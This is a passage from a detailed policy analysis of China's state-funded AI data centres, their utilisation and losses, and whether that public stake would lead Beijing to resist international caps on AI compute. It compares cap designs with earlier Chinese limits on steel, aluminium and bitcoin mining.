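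Others had bought unsuitable chips. Most AI developers write software for Nvidia's CUDA, a set of programming tools, and moving it to another company's chips can mean rewriting and retesting code. CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026) lists this extra work as one of the industry's main problems. Huawei's Ascend chips have fairly complete software, according to Guo, but smaller Chinese brands often lack it. Mixing several brands in one centre makes the work harder.

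Distance reduced demand for sites in the interior as AI use shifted from training towards inference. Guo reports delays of up to 100 milliseconds between some regions and Shanghai, five times the maximum the NDRC claims between provinces and the national hubs. The official figure may describe the trunk network, while customers' own connections are slower. By his account, the west has 32.6 percent of AI compute but only about 11 percent of demand, compared with 55.9 percent and 74 percent in the east.

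The Chinese investigations cited by Data Center Knowledge also found that operators lacked the skills for complex AI work. Guo compares many local governments' approach to property development, in which the owner puts up a building and waits for tenants. But AI customers need someone to keep thousands of chips working together, fix failures quickly and adapt their software.

### Use and rents in 2026

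Demand for AI computing has since grown enormously. Chinese models processed about 100 billion tokens (small pieces of text or other data) a day in early 2024. CAICT reports that the daily total passed 140 trillion in March 2026, and Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* cites official figures of several hundred trillion by July. The need for chips grew more slowly because newer models and software can process more tokens with the same hardware.

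Large cloud companies now complain of shortages. Tang Daosheng, head of Tencent's cloud business, told China Securities Journal in June 2026 that the company had never quite had enough compute. Tencent's capital spending rose only 3 percent in 2025, below its plan, mainly because it couldn't buy enough AI chips. Alibaba's chief executive said that almost no chips in its cloud servers were idle, according to Huxiu.

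Rents also suggest a shortage of the most popular chips, rather than a national glut or a shortage of every type. In September 2026 Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000* put the average monthly rent for an eight-chip H100 server in that region at 82,500 yuan, with offers up to 87,000. One customer offered 100,000 yuan for a short-term rental and still couldn't find one. Servers with Huawei's older 910B rented for 15,000 to 20,000 yuan, and rents for Nvidia's H800 were falling.

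Published utilisation rates seem to conflict partly because they measure different things. Zheng Zheng, a computing executive quoted in Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*, distinguishes between equipment installed in racks, chips allocated to customers, and chips doing useful work. A centre could fill 70 percent of its racks and rent out every chip while many of those chips sit idle, waiting for data.

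*我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (Zhou and Tang, 2026) reports that the official rate of 71.4 percent for June 2026 measures only the share of racks that are filled. It also reports that the national total of 2,185 EFLOPS is at 16-bit precision. The higher estimates of the telecom operators' share assumed an 8-bit total, so they are unlikely to be right, which leaves the share at roughly 8 to 13 percent. UDN's *大陸各地算力需求旺 僅七省上架率超75%* (2026) reports that only seven provinces have filled more than 75 percent of their racks.

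Estimates of actual chip use are much lower. Zhang Jin, a manager at Tencent Cloud, puts the average at less than 30 percent. He multiplies two rough averages, the share of a full load that chips carry (about half) and the share of their potential speed that they reach while working (about 60 percent). His figure reflects slow running as well as unused capacity, so it doesn't mean that 70 percent of chips are switched off. A fully rented cluster would also score poorly if it trained a model at 40 percent of its rated speed.

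CAICT reportedly found that Chinese AI centres supplied about 3.8 billion chip-hours in 2025 and that customers used 1.4 billion, or 36.8 percent. Guo and both Huxiu commentaries cite this rate. But about 434,000 chips running all year would supply 3.8 billion hours, and China's AI compute equalled about 789,000 H100s in mid-2025. That total must have included many slower chips, so the actual number of chips was probably higher still. The 36.8 percent rate therefore probably covers only some of China's AI chips. If it leaves out the private clusters of large AI companies, it understates national use.

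Guo's breakdown by size is more useful than a single average, although he gives no separate source for each range.

| Size of centre | Reported use | Financial result |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips or more | Over 70 percent of racks filled; servers 25–40 percent used | High risk of losses in the first two or three years |
| About 1,000 chips, leading projects | 60–85 percent | Good profits |
| About 1,000 chips, most state-owned or western projects | 25–45 percent | Long-term losses |
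| Under 500 chips | No figure | Mostly losses, apart from some with government or other reliable customers |

He also estimates that supply falls about 17 percent short of demand, comparing June's 2,185 EFLOPS with expected demand of 2,576.5. Global Times gives the second number as a forecast by the research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur of China's capacity in 2026. The gap therefore seems to be capacity that operators have yet to build, not unmet demand.

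Other evidence still points to a shortage of good compute alongside a surplus of poor or badly placed machines. *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) and *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) both describe this split, though Everlyn and colleagues sell data about the market. The 20 to 30 percent figure that Reuters reported in 2025 therefore poorly describes the whole industry in late 2026, but it may still fit many local state projects.

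### Who carries the losses

Whether a local project survives can depend on its chips, because rents differ between them. One centre with about 1,000 chips costs more than 30 million yuan a year to run, according to Huxiu's July commentary. At September 2026 rents, 1,000 H100s would earn about 124 million yuan a year if customers rented them all, so renting out about a quarter of them would cover the running cost. The same number of 910Bs, at a monthly rent of 17,500 yuan a server, would earn only about 26 million yuan a year if fully rented, which is less than the running cost. The comparison is rough because running costs vary between chips, and the 30 million may include depreciation.

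If customers rented 30 percent of the 910Bs, the centre would earn about 8 million yuan a year and lose 22 million. A city-owned company would have to cover the loss from its other businesses, new loans or money from the city. If the city had agreed to rent another 50 percent of the chips, it would pay the company about 13 million a year, which would reduce the company's loss to 9 million. The total public cost would still be 22 million a year unless the city had a use for the chips.

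If the company stops paying and nobody steps in, its bank can postpone the loss by extending the loan, but interest keeps building up. According to etnet, the Central Party School's newspaper, Study Times, warned in November 2026 that failed computing projects could strain local state companies' cash flow and debt over the long term, and even create financial risks. The newspaper blamed local companies that had bought low- and mid-range chips without considering who would use them.

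Private investors bear losses too. Sinnet, a listed data-centre company, lost about 759 million yuan in 2025, when only about 60 percent of its racks were full. More than half of 99 listed companies associated with renting out compute reported lower gross margins in the third quarter of 2025 than a year earlier. The telecom operators are in a better position because small private centres and local state platforms own most of the idle compute, according to Guo.

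Owners can recover some money by selling the chips. Guo reports that some high-end models still fetch 70 percent of their original price after five years, but according to the July commentary, some AI equipment is likely to lose its value within two. Nvidia chips in short supply are much easier to resell than little-known domestic ones. If the 2025 rule on state-funded sites still applies, new local projects can't buy those Nvidia chips, and their public owners will have less to sell if the business fails.

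## Whether public investment gives Beijing a reason to refuse a cap

Many of the owners losing money on idle chips belong to the Chinese state. A government with so much invested in data centres might be expected to refuse any limit on them. That argument has four premises:

1. The state has a large stake in AI compute.
2. A cap would lower the value of that stake.
3. The officials and companies that would lose can influence Beijing's negotiating position.
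4. No stronger interest outweighs theirs.

The first three premises are enough to support the conclusion that Beijing resists caps more than it otherwise would, because a group that loses an internal argument can still delay a decision or demand concessions. The fourth is needed for the stronger claim that public investment decides whether Beijing agrees. But if Beijing would refuse a cap anyway for other reasons, such as military ones, its data centres do not change its decision.

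### A large stake in some places

The three state telecom operators own roughly 8 to 13 percent of China's AI compute. The state as a whole owns a larger share, though its size is uncertain. Subsidies are more widespread than state ownership, and according to Trivium's *Doing Their Own Work Well*, the vast majority of Chinese data centres receive at least some state money.

The state's stake in computing is small next to its other finances. The NDRC forecasts spending on computing networks at an average of 800 billion yuan a year, about 0.6 percent of an economy of roughly 140 trillion yuan, and private companies will pay for part of it. If China Mobile wrote off two years of computing investment, it would lose about 4 percent of its equity. The first premise is therefore true mainly of cities with indebted data centres, the funds that own chipmakers, and the ministries that have published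 targets.

Whether public investment makes Beijing more likely to refuse a cap depends on how Beijing would respond if the data centres were privately owned. If Alibaba and Tencent owned every data centre in China, a cap could destroy just as much value, and their shareholders would object too. Public ownership adds to the resistance only if Beijing cares more about its own losses than about private ones, or if state companies have better access to decision-makers. It could also reduce resistance, since a state that owns both winners and losers can use the winners' gains to compensate the losers.

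### Sunk cost, future returns and debt

A sunk cost is money that no later decision can recover. Suppose a city-owned company has spent 500 million yuan on a data centre with 2,000 AI chips. It still owes a bank 280 million, which the city has guaranteed. The chips have four useful years left and will then be worthless. If customers rented every chip, the centre would earn 200 million yuan a year, but they rent only half, so it earns 100 million and pays 40 million in running costs. Over four years it will collect 240 million after those costs, which is 40 million less than it owes. (The example is invented, and leaves out interest and the extra electricity that busier chips use.)

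The 500 million yuan has been spent and can't be recovered, whether or not Beijing signs a treaty. A cap would do the same harm if the builders had overpaid and spent 800 million. The most it could take away is the 240 million yuan still to come.

The debt doesn't add to that loss, because the company owes the bank 280 million yuan with or without a cap. Counting both the debt and the lost income would count most of the same money twice. But the debt determines who has to pay and when. Without a cap, the city has to pay 40 million yuan, perhaps years from now. If a cap closes the centre, the city has to pay the whole 280 million, and its other companies may have to pay more to borrow. Officials may fight hard against a cap that causes such a sudden loss, even if they could accept a loss spread over years.

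A cap could also damage officials' reputations. An official who approved a half-empty data centre can describe it as an early investment in future demand only while it stays open. A treaty might soften the embarrassment, since the official could blame the closure on it. The risk is greater for leaders who have promised the public more compute and would have to sign the treaty themselves.

### The same data centre under each cap

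A training-run limit would affect this centre only if negotiators set it low. If its chips match the H100 and run at 40 percent of full speed, they would need about two weeks to perform 10²⁴ operations and about four years to perform 10²⁶. The ban that Scher and colleagues proposed could therefore drive away some customers, while a ban at 10²⁷ would affect none. Paperwork might affect the centre sooner, because two of the plans that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would require licences or monitoring. *A Narrow Path* would require them from about 100 H100s and *Keep the Future Human* from about 1,000, so the centre would need approval under both.

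A cap that froze national capacity would probably help the centre's owner, because new customers could not go to a newer site and more of them would rent its idle chips. Beijing's limit on aluminium smelting similarly helped companies that already owned smelters. But a cap below the existing stock would force some owners to switch chips off. If every owner had to switch off a quarter of its chips, this centre could choose idle ones and lose nothing at first. Officials might prefer to close small sites completely, because an empty building is easier to inspect than a room of chips that are supposed to be off. If they closed this centre, it would become a stranded asset, one that loses its value early because a rule stops its use. A limit on the electricity that data centres may use would work like a partial closure.

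Under a growth limit, competitors would keep building, but more slowly, so the centre would fill up gradually. The table uses assumed rental rates of 90 percent of the chips under a freeze and 70 percent under a growth limit.

| Rule | Yearly income after running costs | Total over four years | Left after repaying 280 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 60 million yuan | 240 million | −40 million |
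| Training-run limit that costs it a fifth of its revenue | 40 million | 160 million | −120 million |
| Capacity cap that freezes the national stock | 140 million | 560 million | +280 million |
| Capacity cap that closes the centre | 0 | 0 | −280 million |
| Growth limit | 100 million | 400 million | +120 million |

The gains depend on customers wanting the chips. A centre full of Huawei's older 910B chips would also need higher rents, because by an earlier estimate it might not cover its running costs even when fully rented. A freeze might raise rents, because customers who couldn't find Nvidia chips would have more reason to rewrite their software for Huawei's. The low training-run limit would also expose the small centres to more competition, which the table leaves out, because companies that could no longer use their largest clusters for training would rent them out for other work.

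Higher rents would also raise costs for Chinese AI companies and for the factories and hospitals that use their products. A freeze would therefore help the state as an owner of compute but hurt its plans to spread AI through the economy.

### Chipmakers lose when building slows

A limit on growth can sharply reduce chipmakers' sales even while the installed stock of chips keeps growing. If China's 2,185 EFLOPS of June 2026 grew by 40 percent in the following year, buyers would need 874 EFLOPS of new chips, and another 437 if a fifth of the existing chips wore out. A 10 percent growth limit would cut the expansion to about 219 EFLOPS and leave the replacements unchanged. Sales would fall by half, from 1,311 to 656 EFLOPS, although the stock at the end of the year would be only 21 percent smaller than without the limit. A freeze on the total stock would cut sales by two-thirds.

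Chinese chipmakers have some protection from a cap. By Huxiu's estimates, demand for domestic AI chips could fall by more than a third before SMIC's most advanced lines had spare capacity. Beijing could also reserve sales of replacement chips for domestic firms. A mild growth limit might therefore cost the chipmakers nothing at first, but a freeze would badly hurt them, as well as the Ministry of Finance and the state banks that own the Big Fund.

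The effect of a slowdown on Chinese chipmakers also depends on what it restricts. Plan A would let data centres multiply while the two governments held back research on AI methods, so Chinese chip factories could do well. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement would rather let that research continue but slow it by heavily restricting the supply of compute. Chinese chip factories would bear much of the cost of that approach.

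### A stake that wears out quickly

AI chips lose their value in a few years. If they last five years and lose an equal amount of value each year, 40 percent of their value remains after three years and none after five. If a treaty took four years to negotiate and two more to take effect, the chips installed today would be worth almost nothing by then.

New purchases keep renewing the state's stake, however. China's AI compute grew so fast in the year to June 2026 that roughly 64 percent of it was less than a year old by the end of that period, assuming owners retired few chips. At that pace, the state always owns a large amount of new equipment, and a sudden cap would be costly in any year.

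How much notice Beijing gets therefore matters more than the date a cap takes effect. If Beijing knew five years ahead that a capacity cap was coming, data-centre owners could get down to the limit by not replacing old chips, and would have little left to write off. Buildings, power connections and chip factories last much longer than chips. A city can use a power connection for another industry, but a factory that makes advanced chips has few other uses. A phased cap would therefore help data-centre owners much more than chipmakers.

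### Whether the losers can influence Beijing

Plans for international limits often treat each government as one decision-maker. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that state capacity is task-specific and that Plan A ignores the legislators, courts, agencies and owners who share power in the United States. China has fewer independent institutions but many officials whose interests conflict.

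Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg described how such officials bargain in *Policy Making in China* (1988), a study of large energy projects, including offshore oil and the Three Gorges Dam. A ministry and a province have the same rank, so neither can give the other a binding order. A project that needs both can stall until they reach a deal or a higher leader steps in. In this model, known as fragmented authoritarianism, authority below the top leadership is divided and policy emerges from bargaining.

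Later researchers found more participants in Chinese policymaking. In *Fragmented Authoritarianism 2.0* (2009), Andrew Mertha showed that journalists, campaigners and officials outside the main agencies could affect decisions on dams. Scott Kennedy's *The Business of Lobbying in China* (2005) found that large companies in steel, consumer electronics and software often lobbied ministries directly. Erica Downs (2008) found that the state oil companies could shape energy policy, although the Party kept control of their executives' careers.

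China's entry into the World Trade Organization is a closer comparison, because it involved foreign negotiators and the state telecom companies. The Ministry of Information Industry, MIIT's predecessor, opposed opening the sector to foreign investors. In April 1999 Premier Zhu Rongji took to Washington an offer that included telecoms, and according to press reports, the minister, Wu Jichuan, offered to resign over it. The agreement that November opened the sector despite the ministry's opposition, but limited foreign investors to 50 percent of a venture. The April offer would have allowed them a majority, 51 percent, in some services.

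Xi Jinping has since made this kind of resistance riskier. He has moved decisions from ministries to Party commissions, several of which he leads, and his anti-corruption campaign has reached top executives of state companies. Jiang Jiemin, who had run the oil company CNPC and then the state-asset regulator SASAC, received a 16-year prison sentence in 2015. A telecom executive who hopes for promotion is unlikely to campaign against a treaty that Xi wants.

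Decisions about strategic weapons involved a small circle even before Xi. China signed the treaty banning nuclear tests in 1996, when it had carried out 45 tests and the United States more than 1,000. The leadership signed even though the state's weapons laboratories had an obvious interest in continuing to test. Neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty, but China has announced no test since signing. If Beijing came to see a compute cap as arms control, the nuclear precedent would be a better guide than the studies of steel and oil.

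Ministries and provinces still have some influence under centralisation. Xi's negotiators would depend on MIIT to count China's compute and estimate what a limit would cost, and the ministry could present the figures to favour its own targets. Provinces could also be slow to comply. The Ministry of Finance has a senior position and a large holding in chipmakers, advantages in the negotiation that the city with the half-empty data centre lacks.

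The same centralisation makes leaders' reputations matter more. The top leadership named the computing network as a national priority in April 2026, and leaders can be reluctant to reverse their own decisions even without lobbying from executives.

Some companies might also lobby for a cap. Telecom operators that wanted fewer competitors might welcome a freeze, especially if it protected their right to replace old machines. The third premise is therefore plausible for chipmakers and for ministries with published targets, but weak for cities and data-centre operators. The studies supporting it mostly cover domestic policy before Xi, and nobody outside the leadership can observe how these groups bargain over AI today.

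### Growth, chips and the military

Beijing's economic goals give it a reason to prefer some caps to others. In testimony to the US House of Representatives, Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, said that Chinese policymakers want AI to boost a wide range of industries and aren't aiming for artificial general intelligence, or AI that could match people at most mental work. If he is right, a training-run limit would interfere fairly little with their plans, because factories and hospitals mostly need inference. A capacity cap would interfere more, since inference also needs chips. But MIIT's plans for clusters of 100,000 chips and more suggest that at least part of the government wants very large training runs too.

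Beijing has already put self-reliance ahead of the quantity of compute. Washington had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200s each, according to a Reuters report cited in a Fudan University commentary. The H200 calculates about as fast as the H100, so the full 750,000 chips would have provided about 750 EFLOPS, a third of China's total in June 2026. Shipments still hadn't begun that month, according to Bloomberg. Beijing's preference for domestic chips may explain only part of the delay, because the American rules also required a share of the sales revenue to go to the US government.

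If Beijing did turn those chips down, it was willing to leave data centres waiting in order to guarantee a market for Chinese chipmakers, so maximising compute isn't its overriding goal. That counts against the idea that losses at data centres would decide its policy, but it makes losses at chipmakers matter more. A cap that slowed chipmakers' sales would also slow their technical progress, since factories improve their processes by making more chips.

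US export controls already limit China's access to AI compute. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports that Tencent has delayed its next model and that Alibaba expects slower cloud growth until 2028. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department also restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers, according to Global Times, which could affect Chinese companies that rent compute abroad. A growth limit set above what China can obtain would not restrict it further at first. Beijing might accept a lower limit if Washington lifted the export controls in return.

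Military interests can affect a country's willingness to accept inspections as much as its willingness to limit the number of chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) cites Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can itself endanger a country. An inspector who counts chips at a military site also learns where the site is and how much computing power it has. This objection applies whoever paid for the chips. Exempting military sites would remove the objection, but the other side would then worry about what those sites were doing.

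### Fear of losing control

Fear of advanced AI could push Beijing towards a cap. According to Xinhua, Xi told Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that the two countries should coordinate on AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. This does not commit him to any particular limit. Scher and colleagues judged that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to halt AI development.

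Public investment gives Beijing a reason to object to limits on China, but Beijing may fear American AI more than its own. If it feared falling far behind, it might demand limits on the United States. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a hypothetical crisis in which an American company, working with its government, builds a system that can automate almost all remote work. The United States has about 80 percent of the world's AI chips, and China threatens war unless American development slows. The two sides agree on a mostly one-way arrangement in which China checks that the Americans are moving slowly. Chinese data centres would lose very little under such a deal.

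Aarne and Petrie (2025) argue in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that a lead in AI can widen by speeding up further research, perhaps until it threatens other countries' nuclear deterrents. A country that is behind has more bargaining power before that happens, so it may want to lock in the balance of power early. The leading country would rather promise not to threaten anyone and keep developing. By this reasoning, China should become more interested in a cap as it loses hope of catching up.

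### The objection that a freeze would fix the American lead

If both countries stopped adding compute now, the United States would still have several times as much as China. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, quotes Chinese experts who see American calls for a slowdown as a way to contain China and preserve American dominance. The proposal they were discussing gave them grounds for suspicion. Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, wanted China to cooperate in a global slowdown while the United States kept restricting chip sales to China, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

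How unequal a freeze would be depends on what it covers. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure, but level with China in AI models. David Feith, who supports export controls, describes Chinese compute as scarcer and of lower quality. A freeze on compute would therefore lock in a wider gap than a freeze on model capabilities, where the two sides are closer to level. Trump, however, told reporters in September that the United States led "by at least a year", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, and gave that lead as a reason not to slow down.

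A freeze that fixes the American lead may still be better for China than no freeze, depending on how fast Beijing expects Chinese compute to grow relative to American compute. Suppose the United States has a million H100-equivalents and doubles its compute every year, while China has 200,000. If Chinese compute grew by 40 percent a year, the ratio would go from five to one to about ten to one in two years, and an early freeze would keep China from falling further behind. If Chinese compute grew by 177 percent a year, as it did up to June 2026, the ratio would fall below three to one in the same time, and a freeze would stop China from catching up.

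In Gan's model, the follower starts six months behind the leader and gets 81 percent of its initial progress by learning from it. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to learn and needs 12 months to close the gap. If both sides pause AI capabilities while compute keeps growing, a follower that breaks the agreement after two years needs only 5.7 months to reach the leader's level. These numbers come from a scenario and aren't estimates for China or the United States, but they suggest that Beijing should prefer a pause that lets it keep building data centres, and that Washington should want to limit compute as well.

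### Designs that would answer the objection

Negotiators could divide a limit in several ways. The table starts from the same two stocks and assumes that each country builds up to its limit for four years.

| Design | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at existing stocks | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 5 to 1 |
| Equal ceiling of 500,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 1 to 1 |
| Same growth limit for both, 25 percent a year | about 2,440,000 | about 490,000 | 5 to 1 |
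| Catch-up allowance, 10 percent for the US and 60 percent for China | about 1,460,000 | about 1,310,000 | 1.1 to 1 |

An equal ceiling would answer China's objection most directly, but the United States would have to switch off half its chips. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that China and the members of NATO would sign. If the ceiling applied to each country, the 32 NATO members could together have 32 times as much compute as China, so Beijing would probably demand a ceiling for each bloc instead.

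Proportional limits, such as a freeze or an equal growth rate, are easier for the country in the lead to accept. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 fixed the battleship fleets of the United States, Britain and Japan in a ratio of 5:5:3. Japan came to see its share as a mark of inferiority and left the treaty system in 1936. A five-to-one ratio in compute would be much harder for Beijing to defend at home than five-to-three was for Japan.

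A catch-up allowance lets the country that is behind expand its compute faster until the two are level. It would protect most of the public stake, because Chinese companies could keep building and buying domestic chips. But if China's factories couldn't supply enough chips for 60 percent growth, China couldn't use the full allowance, and Beijing would want access to foreign chips as part of the deal.

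The same feature would worry Washington. In Gan's model, a follower that has as much compute as the leader needs 4.4 months to catch up instead of 12, and deterring it from cheating takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The American security think tank NIPP (2026) already argues that it is to China's advantage to slow everyone else down while it speeds up. NIPP also rejects the idea of counting and capping AI like a class of weapons.

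An equal training-run limit avoids some of this dispute, since the same number would apply to both countries and neither would have to switch off chips. Scher and colleagues admit that their version would give up the American technological lead. But Aarne and Petrie point out that a country with more total compute could use it to find better training methods and get more out of each permitted run, which would leave China at a disadvantage even under an equal limit.

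### Which premises hold for which cap

| Cap | Does it lower the value of the public stake? | Could the losers influence Beijing? | Does another interest matter more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-run limit | Slightly, unless it is very low | Weakly; most are private developers | Probably: the balance with the United States and fear of losing control |
| Capacity cap at the existing stock | Data centres gain, chipmakers lose heavily | Yes, through the chip funds and MIIT | Probably: the American lead and chip self-reliance, both against the cap |
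| Capacity cap below China's existing stock | Yes, for nearly every owner | Yes, and local governments could comply slowly | Only a severe fear of AI, or deep American cuts, would be likely to |
| Growth limit | Data centres gain; chipmakers lose if it is tight | Yes, if it threatens published targets | It depends on whether China may catch up |

The argument that public investment gives Beijing a reason to refuse a cap is strongest for a cap that would make China close working data centres, which the published proposals would rarely do. It is weakest for a high limit on training runs. For a freeze or a tight growth limit, it applies much better to chipmakers than to data centres.

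Beijing has not yet had to decide whether to accept a cap. Trump opposed global rules on AI at the Shenzhen summit, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), so there is no American offer for China to refuse. Chinese complaints about American policy also reveal little about the state's financial stake. In May 2025, for example, the Commerce Ministry accused Washington of depriving other countries of the right to develop advanced chips and AI, according to a translation in Bishop's *Anger over Ascend guidance and "AI containment"* (2025). The ministry spoke of rights and containment and didn't mention losses on data centres, but a government would be unlikely to publicise such losses.

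Beijing's requests in a negotiation would help show whether public investment shapes its position on a cap. If it does, Chinese negotiators would probably ask for long transition periods, exemptions for finished data centres, the right to replace old chips and protection for domestic chipmakers. They would also probably resist a freeze much more than a high limit on training runs. If they rejected both equally, public investment would be a poor explanation, because a high training-run limit would barely affect it.

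Beijing's responses to two hypothetical offers would show more clearly whether it is protecting its public investment or trying to end the American lead in compute. The first offer would freeze both countries at their existing stocks of compute and fully compensate Chinese chipmakers, which would protect the public stake but preserve the American lead. The second would hold both countries to China's existing stock, which would end the lead but halt Chinese expansion without compensation. If Beijing refused the first and accepted the second, that would be strong evidence against the argument that public investment gives it a reason to refuse a cap.

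## When Beijing has capped capacity that it had paid for

China's government has limited several industries in which state companies, cities or state banks had invested: steel, aluminium, bitcoin mining, ozone-depleting chemicals and, in 2025, small data centres. Public investment has therefore not always prevented a cap. The cases differ in how much public money was at stake and how much the limits cost the owners. In most cases, Beijing had its own reasons for wanting less of the product.

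### Steel: closing idle furnaces

The steel industry had the most public money at risk. By the end of 2015, about 30 percent of China's steelmaking capacity was surplus, and the larger mills had a debt ratio of 70 percent, according to Dialogue Earth's *Efforts to cut steel capacity not working*. State banks had made many of the loans, and provinces and cities owned many of the mills. Bohai Steel, which belonged to the city of Tianjin, owed about 192 billion yuan, roughly five times what China Mobile plans to invest in computing networks in 2026.

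In February 2016 the State Council ordered the steel industry to close 100 to 150 million tonnes of yearly capacity within five years and banned new capacity. Local officials had to meet a first-year target of 45 million tonnes, and some feared the cuts would slow growth in their areas. They had reached only 47 percent of it by the end of July, and in mid-August the NDRC told them to speed up, as Fortune's *China's directive on steel and coal capacity cuts worries local officials* (2016) reported.

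By December 2016, officials had far exceeded the year's target for closing steel capacity. The State Council claimed 65 million tonnes of closures, according to SteelOrbis' *State Council* (2017), and other counts went as high as 85 million. S&P Global (2016) noted that officials who beat a target were more likely to be promoted, and that plants that had already shut were the easiest to count. The environmental group Greenpeace and the consultancy Custeel found that most of the closed capacity was already idle. They estimated that China's total capacity rose by 36.5 million tonnes in 2016, according to Steel Technology's *China steel capacity rises in 2016, despite closures* (2017). Xu Zhongbo, a Beijing consultant quoted in AIST's *China Exceeds 2016 Capacity Cut Target, But Much More Remains* (2017), said that steel output had not changed from the year before.

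The central government set up a fund of 100 billion yuan to move displaced coal and steel workers into other jobs, according to IEA's *China's coal and steel capacity cuts and worker re-employment* (2023). The labour minister expected 1.8 million people to lose their jobs, so the fund came to about 55,000 yuan each. Premier Li Keqiang visited the state-owned Wuhan Iron and Steel, which planned to cut 4.42 million tonnes that year, and told companies to keep redundant staff from becoming unemployed, according to China's State Council (2017). Data centres employ few people, so a similar fund for compute would cost little. The larger claims would come from lenders and shareholders, whom the steel fund was not meant to compensate.

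The campaign had more effect in 2017, when the government also shut unlicensed induction furnaces, which melt scrap into cheap construction steel, with a capacity of 140 million tonnes. By the end of that year the industry had closed 120 million tonnes of other capacity, according to Argus Media's *China meets over 80pc of 2018 steel capacity cut target* (2018). It reached the five-year target of 150 million tonnes about two years early.

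Steel production rose anyway, from about 800 million tonnes in 2015 to more than 900 million in 2018 and over a billion in 2020. Part of this increase was not real growth, because official statistics had missed much of the unlicensed steel that legal mills then replaced. But S&P Global's *China's quest for balance* found that the closures helped raise profits, which led companies to produce more and build new plants.

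MIIT, the ministry that now counts computing capacity, tried to prevent this in 2021 with mandatory replacement rules, which generally required a company building a new furnace to close more capacity than it added. OECD's *Global steelmaking capacity reaches new highs* puts China's capacity at 1,146.5 million tonnes in 2021 and 1,135.5 million in 2025, a fall of only 1 percent. Companies often met the requirement by closing old plants that were running at low levels or not at all. A mill could close 1.5 million tonnes of idle furnaces and build 1 million tonnes of new ones, which would reduce its recorded capacity but raise its output by up to a million tonnes.

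Cities could exploit a similar rule in a compute cap in the same way. A city could retire a hall of Huawei 910Bs that nobody rents and use the credit to install chips that customers would use day and night.

MIIT suspended the steel scheme in 2024 and published a stricter draft in October 2025. Under the draft, companies would have to close 1.5 tonnes of capacity for each new tonne of conventional steelmaking capacity and prove that the old plant had been in sustained operation. China could still add up to 38.6 million tonnes of capacity by 2028, not counting closures. Steel output has fallen since 2021, but CREA (2023) attributes the fall to weaker demand as well as government limits on production.

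### Aluminium: a ceiling that companies could grow into

Smelting a tonne of aluminium takes about 13,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity. By 2017 companies were building smelters so fast that they strained the power system, and the government capped capacity at 45 million tonnes a year. Officials enforce the cap by controlling which smelters may exist, though some trade publications describe it as a cap on production.

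By the end of that year the authorities had halted 5.37 million tonnes of "illegal" capacity and 6.19 million tonnes of "non-compliant" capacity, according to an industry official quoted by Reuters (2026). Two private companies in Shandong, China Hongqiao and Xinfa, had to close about 3.2 million tonnes. The enforcement fell heavily on private builders, while the state-owned producer Chalco gained some protection from new competitors. Aluminium is therefore a weaker test than steel of whether Beijing will impose losses on state-owned companies.

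The ceiling also left room for output to grow by 40 percent from the roughly 32 million tonnes China produced in 2017. Output was close to 45 million tonnes by the end of 2025, according to AlCircle's *What happens to aluminium when supply, energy and carbon collide*. For most of those eight years, the rule did more to determine who could add capacity than to limit total output.

A company that wants a new smelter must now close an old one with the same capacity or obtain the quota from another company. Argus Media reports that the producer Wanjiang will demolish its old smelter in Henan in December 2027 as part of such a replacement. This rule makes quotas valuable. If one sold for 5,000 yuan a tonne (an invented price), the owner of an outdated 200,000-tonne smelter could receive a billion yuan for closing it. With tradable compute quotas, the owner of a half-empty data centre could likewise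 be paid to close it.

Producers have pushed output slightly past the ceiling without building new smelters. In the first four months of 2026 they made 15.33 million tonnes, a rate of about 46.6 million a year. An analyst quoted in Mining Weekly's *China's aluminium output surge tests capacity and demand limits* estimates that technical upgrades let smelters run about 3 percent above their official capacity, which accounts for most of the excess. A similar ceiling on compute would be much harder to maintain, because a new generation of chips can double the calculations a data centre performs with the same electricity.

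Aluminium smelters' profits were strong in September 2026, even though inventories had more than doubled earlier in the year and Chinese demand was growing by only about 1 percent. The cap on capacity helped by keeping new competitors out, but Reuters also credits very cheap alumina, the main raw material, whose production Beijing has not capped.

Since they can't expand at home, Chinese companies are building smelters abroad. A Chinese-backed plant in Indonesia opened in 2025 with 480,000 tonnes of capacity, and Xinfa plans an industrial park in Kazakhstan with 2.4 million tonnes. The first phase of a smelter in Angola uses equipment shipped from China. Alibaba and ByteDance already train models in Southeast Asia to use chips they can't get at home, so a cap that covered only data centres inside China would probably push more of their compute overseas.

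Aluminium smelters are also unusually easy to police. One that makes 500,000 tonnes a year draws about 770 megawatts, a load nobody can hide from the grid company. Central inspectors also check for unauthorised expansion during environmental inspections of the provinces, according to Fastmarkets' *China issues plan for non-ferrous metals industry*. An AI data centre with 10,000 H100s draws only about 10 megawatts, including cooling.

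### Bitcoin mining: a fast ban that leaked

The 2021 ban on bitcoin mining is the only one of the five cases in which Beijing outlawed a use of computing. Miners compete for new bitcoins by using racks of specialised chips to guess numbers. These chips can't train AI models, but officials enforcing the ban had to find the machines and get them switched off, as they would under some compute caps.

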